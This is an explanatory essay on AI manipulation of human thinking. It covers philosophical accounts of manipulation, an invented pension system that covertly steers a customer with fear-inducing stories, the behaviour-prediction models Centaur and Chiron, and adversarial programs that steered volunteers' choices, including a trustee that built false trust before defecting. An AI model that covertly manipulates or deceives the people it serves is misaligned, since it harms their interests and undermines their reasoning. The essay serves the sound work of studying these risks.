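# How advanced AI could move from predicting and prescribing human behaviour to manipulating human thinking

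## What prediction, prescription and manipulation are

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems predict what people will buy, watch and believe, and recommend what they should do next. They could also change how people think by bypassing their reasoning, and researchers worry that they will do this more effectively as AI improves. Prediction means estimating what a person or group will think or do. Prescription means selecting or recommending what a person should see, choose or do. Steering means moving people's beliefs or behaviour towards a target, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is steering that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning.

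Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. Definitions vary, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) shows. OpenAI's founding charter emphasises economic performance, while a definition common in expert surveys requires only that a system do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best people at almost all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, quoted on the AI Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence* page, includes social skills, so an ASI by this definition would be better than any human at winning people over. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets an even higher standard, comparing ASI with large organisations of people.

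### One pension, three systems

Irene is 57 and has £100,000 in a pension. Her provider uses prediction to decide how much cash to hold. Its system estimates a 30 per cent chance that she will move the money within a year, and she never sees this figure.

A second system recommends a fund, which is prescription. It asks Irene when she wants to retire and how large a loss she could bear, compares the funds' charges, and puts one fund at the top of a list. The advice may be good or bad, and she can ignore it.

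The provider has set a third system to move as many customers as possible into one fund, which would charge Irene £1,200 a year, while her present fund charges £300. The system has learned from her records that she opens the app late at night after markets fall. On those nights it sends her news stories about pensioners who lost their savings. The stories are true but have nothing to do with her present fund. She moves her money to the more expensive fund in the third week.

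Tailoring the messages to Irene is not wrong in itself. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, see little inherent harm in personalisation, since a responsible adviser also picks the reasons that matter to the client. But they point out that it makes manipulation more effective. For example, fearmongering works better on someone prone to anxiety.

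### What makes the third system manipulative

Most people would call the midnight stories manipulation, but it is harder to say why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes decades of disagreement on that question.

The common view that manipulation bypasses reason is either too narrow or too broad. Taken strictly, it includes hypnosis, or subliminal advertising if that worked as well as people imagine, but excludes the pension system, because Irene reads the stories, thinks about them and decides. If any non-rational influence counts, it includes the system but also a graphic warning about smoking, which frightens people with good reason. One could answer that a fitting fear is part of reasoning well, but deciding which fears are fitting brings back the original question. Later accounts look instead for damage to a person's reasoning.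 Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons in order to make her respond badly, which describes Irene's three weeks fairly well.

Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms, and that to manipulate people is to try to make their mental states fall short of those norms. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Irene believes nothing false, but her fear exceeds the risk in her present fund, and she dwells on strangers' ruin when she should be thinking about an extra £900 a year. This is trickery, but the system could also have pressured her without tricking her, by sending a plain reminder every day until she gave in to make it stop. Noggle's 2025 "mistake account" tries to cover such cases by treating surrender to pressure as the mistake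 of acting against one's better judgement, though whether all pressure works that way is unresolved. Philosophers also dispute whether the standard that counts is the manipulator's or an objective one. The objective standard is much easier to apply to software, which may hold no view on how frightened Irene ought to be.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Irene does not know that the system chooses which nights to act, so her case counts as manipulation under this definition. AI researchers still build on the idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the system hides from the user.

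In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk describes Irene, an expert in online marketing who recognises that advertisements for baby products are targeting her as she nears thirty. She tries to ignore them but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. If only hidden influence can manipulate, Irene was not manipulated, because she saw through the campaign. Klenk finds this backwards, because whether someone manipulates should depend on what the manipulator does, not on how alert the victim is. Defining manipulation as hidden also encourages governments to educate the public when they should be regulating firms. A defender of the definition can reply that a person who sees the influence and yields has simply acted on a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it holds people in Irene's position to a demanding standard.

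The pressure account fits daily nagging best. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) placed manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. In their example, an unconvinced patient takes a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. The account also covers an app that kept telling Irene how disappointed her adviser would be. It does not cover the midnight stories, because they attach no penalty to staying put. Most writers on pressure accept this, because they regard pressure as only one way of manipulating.

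On Klenk's own proposal, someone manipulates when they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons for it. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness. A later essay, *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaced the word with "indifference", because a schemer may plan with great care. The proposal suits software that selects messages by results. The pension system sends whichever message moves the most money, and would have sent a table of charges if that had moved more. But the proposal is also broad. It would count a system that ranked funds purely by how often people tap on them, even if its top fund were the right one for Irene, and it would count parents who get a small child to behave without explaining why. Klenk accepts this, and does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

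Some philosophers have given up on a single definition. Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them necessary, with no sharp boundary. People can still judge AI systems without a single definition, because the midnight stories count as manipulation on nearly every account. The disputes concern influence that people notice, and influence that a machine arrives at without regard to reasons. A definition based on whether influence bypasses a person's reasoning or wears it down covers both the fear and the nagging.

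### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudges

Rational persuasion steers a person with honest reasons and evidence that they can inspect and reject. A system that showed Irene the two charges side by side and left her to decide would be persuading her rationally. El-Sayed and colleagues add that arguments in technical language she could not follow would be disguised manipulation. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound research and shame the client's body in the same session. Like many researchers, they use "persuasion" for both the honest and the manipulative kind, so a finding that an AI system is persuasive does not show which kind it used.

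Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and it is one form of manipulation. People can also manipulate others by saying only true things. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who keeps another person off a plane by talking about real recent crashes.

Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option, but they can still weigh their options. If the provider froze Irene's account until she agreed to the transfer, she would know exactly why she agreed.

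Whether nudges count as manipulation is contested. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term for subtle, non-coercive influences that designers build into a choice so that people choose better, such as making a low-fee fund the default. Defenders argue that some arrangement is unavoidable, since one fund has to come first on the screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but a man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door still does wrong. Philosophers have not agreed which psychological mechanisms turn a nudge into manipulation. A default looks harmless if Irene can see it and change it with one tap, but not if the provider relies on her never finding it.

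### Whether a machine has to intend it

Many definitions of manipulation require intent, and it is unclear what intent would be in software. Even in people, manipulation may require less intent than these definitions suggest. Marcia Baron argues that wanting a result and being reckless about the means is enough, and that people can manipulate others without knowing it. Kate Manne describes a woman whose extravagant presents make her neglectful relatives feel guilty, though she never consciously intends this. An algorithm that tests notifications and keeps those that raise sales can involve even less intent, because the notifications may work through guilt or fear without anyone having thought of either.

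One response is to drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Another is to keep it and either deny that the algorithm manipulates or allow that it does so only in a looser sense. Klenk's account instead uses indifference to reasons as the criterion, and a further option is to attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* requires influence to be non-accidental, a criterion that covers recommender systems (software that chooses what each user sees) and AI that generates text.

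Carroll and colleagues study manipulation that no designer intended. They offer no single definition, and propose four marks: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues recommend looking for such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph of what the system decides, what its decisions affect and what its training maximises. Let *s*ₜ be Irene's state of mind on night *t*, *a*ₜ the message the system sends, and *r*ₜ its reward, say 1 if she moves her money and 0 if she does not. The message *a*ₜ alters her state of mind the next night, *s*ₜ₊₁, which affects that night's reward, *r*ₜ₊₁. A system that maximises the sum of its rewards therefore has an incentive to change her state of mind tonight to raise tomorrow's reward. A system that maximised only tonight's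 reward would not have that incentive, though it could still exploit her current mood.

A system may have an incentive but never act on it because it lacks the data or ability. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about whether machines have minds and does not excuse their designers. One possible test for intent is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If Irene muted the night-time messages and the stories then appeared in her morning email, that would be evidence of intent.

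Covertness is the degree to which Irene is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking her is a poor way to measure it, because people misjudge how software works and the question itself can prompt a yes. Carroll and colleagues still think manipulation probably requires covertness, which Klenk disputes. Harm is also hard to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system. Irene might have had a rival's app, or no app at all. Each baseline gives a different answer, and choosing one requires judging which changes in a person are bad.

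### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which is the wrong in how someone influences a person, from outcome harm, which is the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. If the system plays on Irene's fears to persuade her to buy the expensive fund, she has suffered a process harm even if the fund doubles in value and she retires richer. If an honest adviser persuades her to buy a cheap fund and it collapses, she has suffered only an outcome harm.

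Not every philosopher accepts that there is a process harm. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, that manipulation relies on their doing so, and that much of it is benign, including in courtship. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only where it infringes some independent right. A more common view is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning there is always a reason against it, but a stronger reason can outweigh that one, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On this view, the provider cannot defend the midnight stories just by pointing to Irene's balance.

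The choice between the two harms affects what a tester or regulator looks for. Outcomes depend heavily on the person, so a developer can hardly foresee them all. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. Manipulative techniques, by contrast, are visible in a model's output before anyone is harmed. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore count these techniques separately from changes in what people believe and do. But the European Union's ban on manipulative AI applies only when the AI causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

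### How a system passes from one relation to another

Prediction does not become manipulation by itself. The provider's forecasting system could become far more accurate and still have no effect on Irene, as long as its training rewards only matching what she does and it has no means of reaching her. For it to affect her, its objective, its means of acting, or the feedback it learns from would have to change.

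If the forecaster can send Irene messages, it can raise its accuracy by making her easier to model as well as by modelling her better, even if its objective stays the same. Carroll and colleagues note that recommender systems could also have an incentive to make users more predictable, because predictable users can be easier to keep engaged. Changing the objective can also create a problem, even if the system's means stay the same. If the advising system is rewarded for completed transfers rather than for how well the fund suits the customer, telling Irene something true and calming about her present fund would reduce its reward. A change in feedback is harder to notice. When qualified advisers grade the recommendations, the system learns to satisfy them. If Irene's taps are used as the grades instead, it learns what makes her tap, and if it optimises over a year of taps, it has time to change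 her.

A system also doesn't have to go through the three relations in order. A language model, trained to produce text from a large body of human writing, can imitate the manipulation it finds in novels without forecasting anyone's behaviour or being rewarded for success. A crude scare message sent to a million customers will influence some of them, even if the sender has no model of Irene. A system can also go back to prediction. If a provider stopped the third system's messages but kept its estimates, the system would be a forecaster again.

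Greater skill changes the means a system has of acting. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system with little power over people has little to gain from trying to change them, while one that can influence them easily will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward usually depends in some way on what people do. The same objective could therefore be harmless in a less skilled system but dangerous in one with the social skills of Bostrom's superintelligence.

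## Chiron and Centaur, models that predict what people will do

The pension provider's first system estimated only the chance that Irene would move her money. Researchers have since built two models, Centaur and Chiron, to predict people's choices and answers across many situations. Both began as ordinary language models.

A language model gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. If the text is a transcript of a psychology experiment that stops just before a participant makes a choice, those probabilities forecast the choice. A model trained only on general text makes rough forecasts. Researchers can make them more accurate by training the model further on transcripts of real experiments, which is called fine-tuning.

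### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on text versions of 160 experiments, covering 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, while others test memory or planning. The model was scored only on how well it predicted the participants' responses, so it learned to predict choices and not the wording of the instructions. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor, because the team left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

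The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by averaging −log *p* across choices, where *p* is the probability the model had given to what the person actually did, so a perfect forecaster would score zero. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and the models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments scored 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of 64 per cent to the choice the person made, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

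Centaur also handled some changes that were not in its training data, such as a familiar game with magic carpets instead of spaceships, or a two-option game with a third option added. It did less well on logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data. It still predicted people's answers better than Llama did, but it typically assigned a probability of only 19 per cent to the answer a person chose.

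### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

When Centaur predicts someone's fiftieth choice, it has read the previous forty-nine. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, show how much this helps. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and their payout rates swap after fifty turns. A person notices after several turns and changes machine. A model that always predicts the person will repeat their last choice will be right on most turns and wrong mainly when the person changes machine. But if that model plays the game alone, it stays with the first machine long after the swap.

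Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play this game with its own earlier choices as input. It responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched machines. Llama predicted individual choices less well but adapted better. The test compared Centaur with a textbook learning formula rather than with people, so it is better evidence that Centaur fails to adapt than that it departs from human behaviour.

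A second game did use human data. People explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, and Centaur did not reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur won about as much as people did in the same game and explored to a similar degree. The two teams used different measures, and a model can match people's total winnings without matching how their choices change over a game.

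Other critics object that Centaur explains nothing about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same method would fit almost any data with regularities, including behaviour no human shows, such as memories that get easier to recall as time passes. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) found that other language models came close to Centaur's fit on one well-known task when given only a description of how the task worked. These objections are serious for cognitive science but matter less to someone who only wants forecasts. Centaur's failure when acting on its own matters more to them, because simulating how a person would respond over a long conversation means predicting each reply without the person's real earlier replies to correct errors.

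### Digital twins

Companies already sell digital twins, which make more personal predictions. A digital twin is a language model that is given a large amount of information about one real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

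The twins' accuracy was 0.748, on a measure where a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. For comparison, random answers scored 0.629, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and a model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. The hundreds of other answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy.

They helped somewhat more with telling people apart. The average correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' answers was 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for the demographic ones, where 1 would mean the answers rose and fell exactly together and 0 would mean no relation. An earlier study of twins had reported a much higher figure, but it compared answers across questions for each person, and a model can do well on that comparison by knowing which statements most people agree with.

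Peng and colleagues identify five systematic distortions. The twins differed too little from one another, relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, showed ideological biases, and answered more rationally than people do.

### How Chiron works

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) introduced Chiron in November in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They attribute much of the distortion to chatbot training, which rewards answers that people find helpful and socially acceptable and so favours typical ones. To build Chiron, they fine-tuned an open Chinese model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on three tasks at once. Their training and test data contain 288,307 records of real and simulated people, about 1.4 million answers and choices, and 78 social science experiments.

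The first task is to measure traits. Chiron reads a person's essays, posts or questionnaire answers and scores 109 traits, from anxiety to honesty. A chatbot that has to state a rating in words tends to flatter, so Chiron's scores come directly from its internal state. After reading the records, the model holds a long list of numbers, *h*, that summarises the person. Subtracting the average across people, *μ*, leaves what is distinctive about this one. The model also learns a direction, *v*, for each trait, and then computes

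score = *a* × cos(*h* − *μ*, *v*) + *b*

where *h* has been scaled to length one, and the cosine is 1 if the two directions match and −1 if they are opposite. The constants *a* and *b* fit the result to the trait's scale. Training pulls the scores towards people's own test results. Few data sets pair writing with such results, so the team added 15,250 stories by a language model, which another model had compared in pairs to judge which showed more of a trait.

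The second task is to predict one person's answers. The team hid some of each person's questionnaire responses and trained Chiron to recover them from the rest. For bloggers, they extracted statements about habits and values, hid a quarter of them, and turned each hidden statement into a four-option question.

The third task is to simulate a population. Published experiments usually report averages and spreads but not each participant's answers. Ye and colleagues used other language models to simulate participants, then edited their answers until the averages, spreads and differences between groups matched the published ones. Chiron then trained on many different answers to the same prompt, which taught it how much people vary. To simulate a new experiment, the team samples one set of answers from Chiron for each participant in the original study.

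### What Chiron's scores mean

Chiron's trait scores had an average correlation of 0.390 with what people reported about themselves, which means the scores account for about 15 per cent of the differences between people (0.390 squared). The three leading general models in the comparison, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reached 0.320 to 0.353. Results varied widely by trait. Chiron reached 0.64 for anxiety in writing about the COVID-19 pandemic but only 0.25 for agreeableness on Reddit, where all three general models did slightly better.

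Chiron scored 0.504 on individual answers, meaning that it chose the same option as the person about half the time, averaged across 29 sets of questions. The three leading models scored between 0.393 and 0.418. With five options, a random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time. The paper's headline improvement of 28.4 per cent compares Chiron with the weakest of the three leading models. Its improvement over the best, GPT-6 Sol, is 21 per cent. The team switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered the general models' scores.

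Much of Chiron's lead depends on material it was trained on. Four of the 29 sets were absent from its prediction training, and on those its score fell to 0.391, against 0.312 to 0.370 for the leading models. Three of those four still appeared in its training on traits. On the fourth, a personality survey called SAPA-2022, Chiron scored 0.343 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.340, a gap well within the margin of error. Chiron has therefore not been shown to predict individuals better than a general model when the questions are entirely new to it.

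The simulated populations did better. An experiment might test whether one wording of a job offer makes people more willing to accept than another. Chiron correctly predicted the direction of the difference in 38 of 42 such comparisons (90.5 per cent), all from studies outside its training. The other models got 33 to 35 right, and random guessing would get 21 right on average.

Chiron was also much better at judging how large the differences were. Researchers often measure an effect by Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. If two averages differ by half a point and the answers spread by one point, *d* is 0.5. If a model's simulated people all answer nearly alike, with a spread of 0.1, the same gap gives a *d* of 5. This lack of variation is the leading models' main fault, and their average error in *d* was between 1.254 and 3.895.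 Chiron's was 0.224, still about the size of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. With this fault corrected, however, Chiron detected only 20 of the statistically significant effects, compared with 29 to 31 for the other models, though it correctly found no effect in 14 cases, compared with their 2 to 5.

### How far Chiron answers the critics

Chiron simulates an experiment without seeing any real participant's answers, so in one sense it passes the harder test that Centaur failed. But Chiron treats a person's records as a snapshot, and Ye and colleagues chose only studies without repeated rounds of interaction. They did not test whether Chiron would adapt over fifty turns of a game or a long conversation.

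Of the five distortions in digital twins, Chiron most directly addresses the lack of variety. On Reddit data, its trait scores spread 57 per cent as widely as people's own reports, against 38 to 41 per cent for the leading models. The Qwen model it was built from already reached 52 per cent. Chiron's ratings are also less flattering. The Reddit users rated themselves below the midpoint on conscientiousness. The leading models rated them above it on average, and Chiron rated them slightly below. The paper does not test separately for stereotyping, unequal treatment of groups, ideological bias or excessive rationality. It also does not compare Chiron with a model given only demographic facts, the comparison that revealed the twins' weakness, so it is unclear how much of the 0.504 result comes from information about the individual.

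Chiron provides a little of the explanation that Orr and colleagues ask for, because its trait scores move with its predictions. When the team replaced three disorganised habits in an invented person's record with organised ones, the conscientiousness score rose from −0.33 to 0.89, and the predicted liking for keeping employee records rose from 2.3 to 4.4 out of 5. This shows what the model's forecast depends on, but a real person's choice may depend on other things.

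### What a manipulator would gain

Suppose the pension provider had 500 versions of its midnight message. Testing them all on customers would take time and could draw complaints. A model that forecasts how a group will respond could rank the messages before any customer saw one.

General models could already do some of this before Chiron. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments involving 119,330 people. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of humans. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the forecasts and the real effects. Accuracy stayed high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended,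 so the model was not just recalling results. GPT-4 was less accurate on a second set of 15 megastudies, but still about as accurate as pooled expert forecasts. Megastudies compare many interventions at once, so they are closer to the provider's problem.

GPT-4 overestimated the effects about twofold, according to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. This would mislead a health department deciding whether a campaign was worth its cost. It matters less to a manipulator, because doubling every effect leaves the ranking of the messages unchanged. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. As Bickley points out, a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone choose the most harmful from an existing set, which safeguards that only block writing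 would not prevent.

Models are better at comparing messages than at estimating what people think. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer was about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, roughly the error expected from asking ten people. An error like this cancels out in a comparison of two messages if it affects both equally.

Predicting Irene herself is much harder, because averaging over a thousand people removes most of what is peculiar to each of them, while a forecast about one person has to get those peculiarities right. People are also inconsistent. The figures Peng and colleagues cite from an earlier test of the twins imply that people matched their own previous answers with an accuracy of only about 82 per cent, which sets a rough ceiling for any predictor on those questions, however intelligent. Current models fall well short of that ceiling,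 and greater general ability has not reliably closed the gap. The leading models predicted individuals slightly better than the smaller Qwen model did, but they misjudged the size of group effects more badly.

Weak prediction can still be effective at scale. If half of a million customers respond only to a frightening message and the other half only to a flattering one, sending messages at random would succeed with 500,000 of them. A model that guessed each customer's type correctly 55 per cent of the time would succeed with 550,000. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, a study of how Serbian participants reacted to social media posts, raises the same concern. Its agents scored 0.29 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they needed no special training and little expertise to run.

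Ye and colleagues warn that models like theirs could enable targeted persuasion or manipulation, and call for human oversight. They say Chiron is for research only and rule out covert profiling and automated decisions about hiring, credit or insurance. They have put the model, its code and its data online, so whether those limits are followed depends largely on the people who download it.

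## A program trained to steer people's choices in the laboratory

Centaur and Chiron forecast what people will do but cannot influence them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan connected a much simpler forecasting model to a second program, which used the model to work out how to steer people. They tested the second program on volunteers in three games and reported that it moved people towards its target in all three.

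### From predictor to adversary

The team first built a predictor for each game. Each predictor was a recurrent neural network, which processes events one at a time and summarises them in a short list of numbers called its internal state. After each turn, the network updated this state using the player's action and whether it was rewarded, then gave a probability for each possible next action. The networks were trained to minimise the same −log *p* score as Centaur. They were tiny; Dezfouli and colleagues report in their supplement that the one for the main game had ten units.

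The researchers then stopped training the predictor and trained a second program, the adversary, to control it. The predictor stood in for a person because real people would have been far too slow for the hundreds of thousands of training steps. The adversary was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. On each turn, it read the predictor's internal state and set what the game would do next. The predictor then chose an action, and the adversary earned a reward if the action was the intended one. Because training maximised the total reward over a whole game, the adversary could give up a reward early on to gain several later.

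Finally, the team tested the adversary on real players. The predictor now followed each person's choices instead of making its own, and updated its internal state, which the adversary read before setting the next turn. The predictor had not changed since it was a harmless forecaster, but the adversary, which had an objective and a means of acting, was now using its forecasts.

### The two-button game

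The main game comes from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), which announced a competition to find the best way of biasing people's choices. A player presses one of two buttons 100 times. After each press, the player sees a smiley face if it earned a cent or a sad face if it earned nothing, but never learns what the other button would have paid. Before each press, the program sets whether each button will pay on that turn, and it cannot change this afterwards. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each button over the game, so it controls only their timing. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules.

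Dezfouli and colleagues trained the predictor on 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then recruited 157 new players online and had the adversary try to steer them towards one target button. The new players chose it 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected when both buttons give equal rewards. The 50 per cent baseline is an assumption, because no control group played with randomly timed rewards, but a natural preference for one side is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

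A short invented game shows how the timing of rewards alone can steer a person's choices. The program tries to get the player to choose the left button, and each button carries four rewards over eight turns.

| Turn | Button that would pay | Player presses | Player sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | Smiley face |
| 2 | Left | Left | Smiley face |
| 3 | Right | Left | Sad face |
| 4 | Neither | Right | Sad face |
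| 5 | Left | Left | Smiley face |
| 6 | Right | Left | Sad face |
| 7 | Both | Left | Smiley face |
| 8 | Right | Left | Sad face |

The player has won on four of seven presses of the left button and did not win on the only press of the right, so the player has good reason to prefer the left. But both buttons offered the same number of rewards, and someone who knew the schedule could have won seven times instead of four.

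The trick depends on predicting when the player is about to press left, so that the program can place the right button's rewards on those turns. If the program can find turns when the player is 90 per cent likely to press left, the player will discover only two or three of 25 such rewards on average, compared with twelve or thirteen for a player who presses at random.

Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversary against simulated players to see what tactics it had learned. It often began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the player was choosing the target consistently, the adversary rewarded that button less often, saving rewards for later, and used up the other button's rewards while the player wasn't choosing it. If the player strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after an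 unrewarded try of the other button, so the adversary placed a reward on the other button immediately after each such try, when the player was likely to miss it.

These tactics worked much less well on a kind of chooser the adversary had not trained against. The team trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each button's reward and favours the button with the higher estimate. That adversary steered Q-learning to the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but the model of human players only 58.1 per cent of the time. The adversary trained on the human model reached 55.2 per cent against Q-learning. The steering therefore depended on an accurate model of how people in particular learn, rather than on a reward schedule that would sway any reward-seeking chooser.

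The model was imperfect, as the adversary reached 76.4 per cent against simulated humans, six percentage points more than against real ones. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people whose play trained the model may have differed from those who faced the adversary. They also warn that an adversary can push players into situations that never arose in ordinary play, where the model has little data on which to base its predictions.

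### Whether this was manipulation

The adversary made no statements, and every smiley face was worth a real cent, but players could still get the false impression that the other button paid less. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe a vicious circle in the same game. The less often people try a button, the easier it is to hide its rewards, so their next try is also likely to go unrewarded.

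The adversary chose the evidence the players reasoned from, much as the pension provider selected true midnight stories for their effect on Irene. It arguably did not bypass the players' reasoning altogether, because preferring the button that has given more rewards is sensible. The influence was hidden, and the adversary would have used any timing that raised its own reward, so the case fits both the definition based on covertness and Klenk's, which is based on indifference to reasons.

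The adversary was given no knowledge of persuasion and learned its tactics in training, where it earned one point for each press of the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues instead wrote a program by hand, on the theory that people are drawn to regular patterns, and entered it in Dan and Loewenstein's competition. It rewarded every second press of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and broke off the pattern whenever the player tried the other button. Its 262 players chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, more than with any other entry and almost exactly the learned adversary's figure, though the two programs faced different groups of players. In this game, reinforcement learning therefore did about as well as a good psychological idea. Its advantage is that the same procedure can be used on another game without anyone having to think of new tactics.

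Results from the hand-written program also give a rough idea of how much money people lose by being steered. Its players won about 25 cents on average, no more than they would have earned by pressing at random. Those who divided their presses fairly evenly won 28 cents, while the rest won 24.6 cents.

### Causing mistakes and building trust

The second game tested response inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual action. Players saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for one kind, such as an orange circle, but not for another, such as a blue triangle. Nine in ten shapes required a press, so pressing became a habit. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about each player's responses.

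Dezfouli and colleagues trained the predictor on 770 people who saw the shapes in random order, then tested the adversary on 139 others. Players averaged 11.7 errors against the adversary and 9.5 with a random order, a rise of 23 per cent but only about two extra errors in 350 shapes. The analysis left out anyone with 32 or more errors, which removes inattentive players but would also remove any players the adversary had affected most. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes late in the game, when people were more likely to press by mistake. It did not put them all at the end, probably because players who saw many in a row would have become alert.

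The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units of play money, each worth a cent, and could send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee, played by the adversary, returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the tripled sum. The predictor had trained on data from 232 people whose trustee repaid at random. They generally invested more after a generous repayment.

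The team trained two adversaries for this game. One received a reward equal to the money it kept in each round. Playing against 209 people, it made high repayments early, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random trustee. The high early repayments come close to deception, even without words, because investors could reasonably take them as a sign of how the trustee would behave later.

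The other adversary's only reward came at the end of the game, and was larger the closer the two players' total earnings were. Suppose the investor sends *x* units and the trustee returns a fraction *ρ* of the tripled sum. The investor then has 20 − *x* + 3*xρ* for that round and the trustee has 3*x*(1 − *ρ*). These are equal when

*ρ* = (2*x* − 10) / 3*x*

so an investment of 10 units calls for a repayment of one third, which leaves each player with 20. If the investor sends less than 5 units, the investor ends the round ahead even when the trustee returns nothing. To equalise earnings, this adversary therefore had to persuade cautious people to invest more, and it too began with generous repayments. Against 155 people, it produced a smaller gap in earnings than either the random trustee or the selfish adversary.

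Both adversaries used repayments to raise people's investments. They differed only in their objectives, and someone watching the opening rounds could easily have mistaken the selfish one for the fair one. The fair one led to a more even split of the money, but it was still a hidden program shaping people's choices without giving them reasons.

### From games to ordinary life

The experiments do not show that people would be as easy to steer when choosing a pension or a political candidate. Players received 40 cents for taking part and could earn at most 50 cents more in the two-button game, so they had little reason to examine what was happening. They also had no one to discuss the game with and no way to look up what each button paid. In a statement by CSIRO (2021), the Australian national science agency that led the work, Dezfouli described the possible implications as "quite staggering"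 but called the research "theoretical".

In other ways, people were harder to steer in the games than they would be in ordinary life. A company doesn't have to offer equal rewards for two products, and it can change its prices, wording and images as well as its timing.

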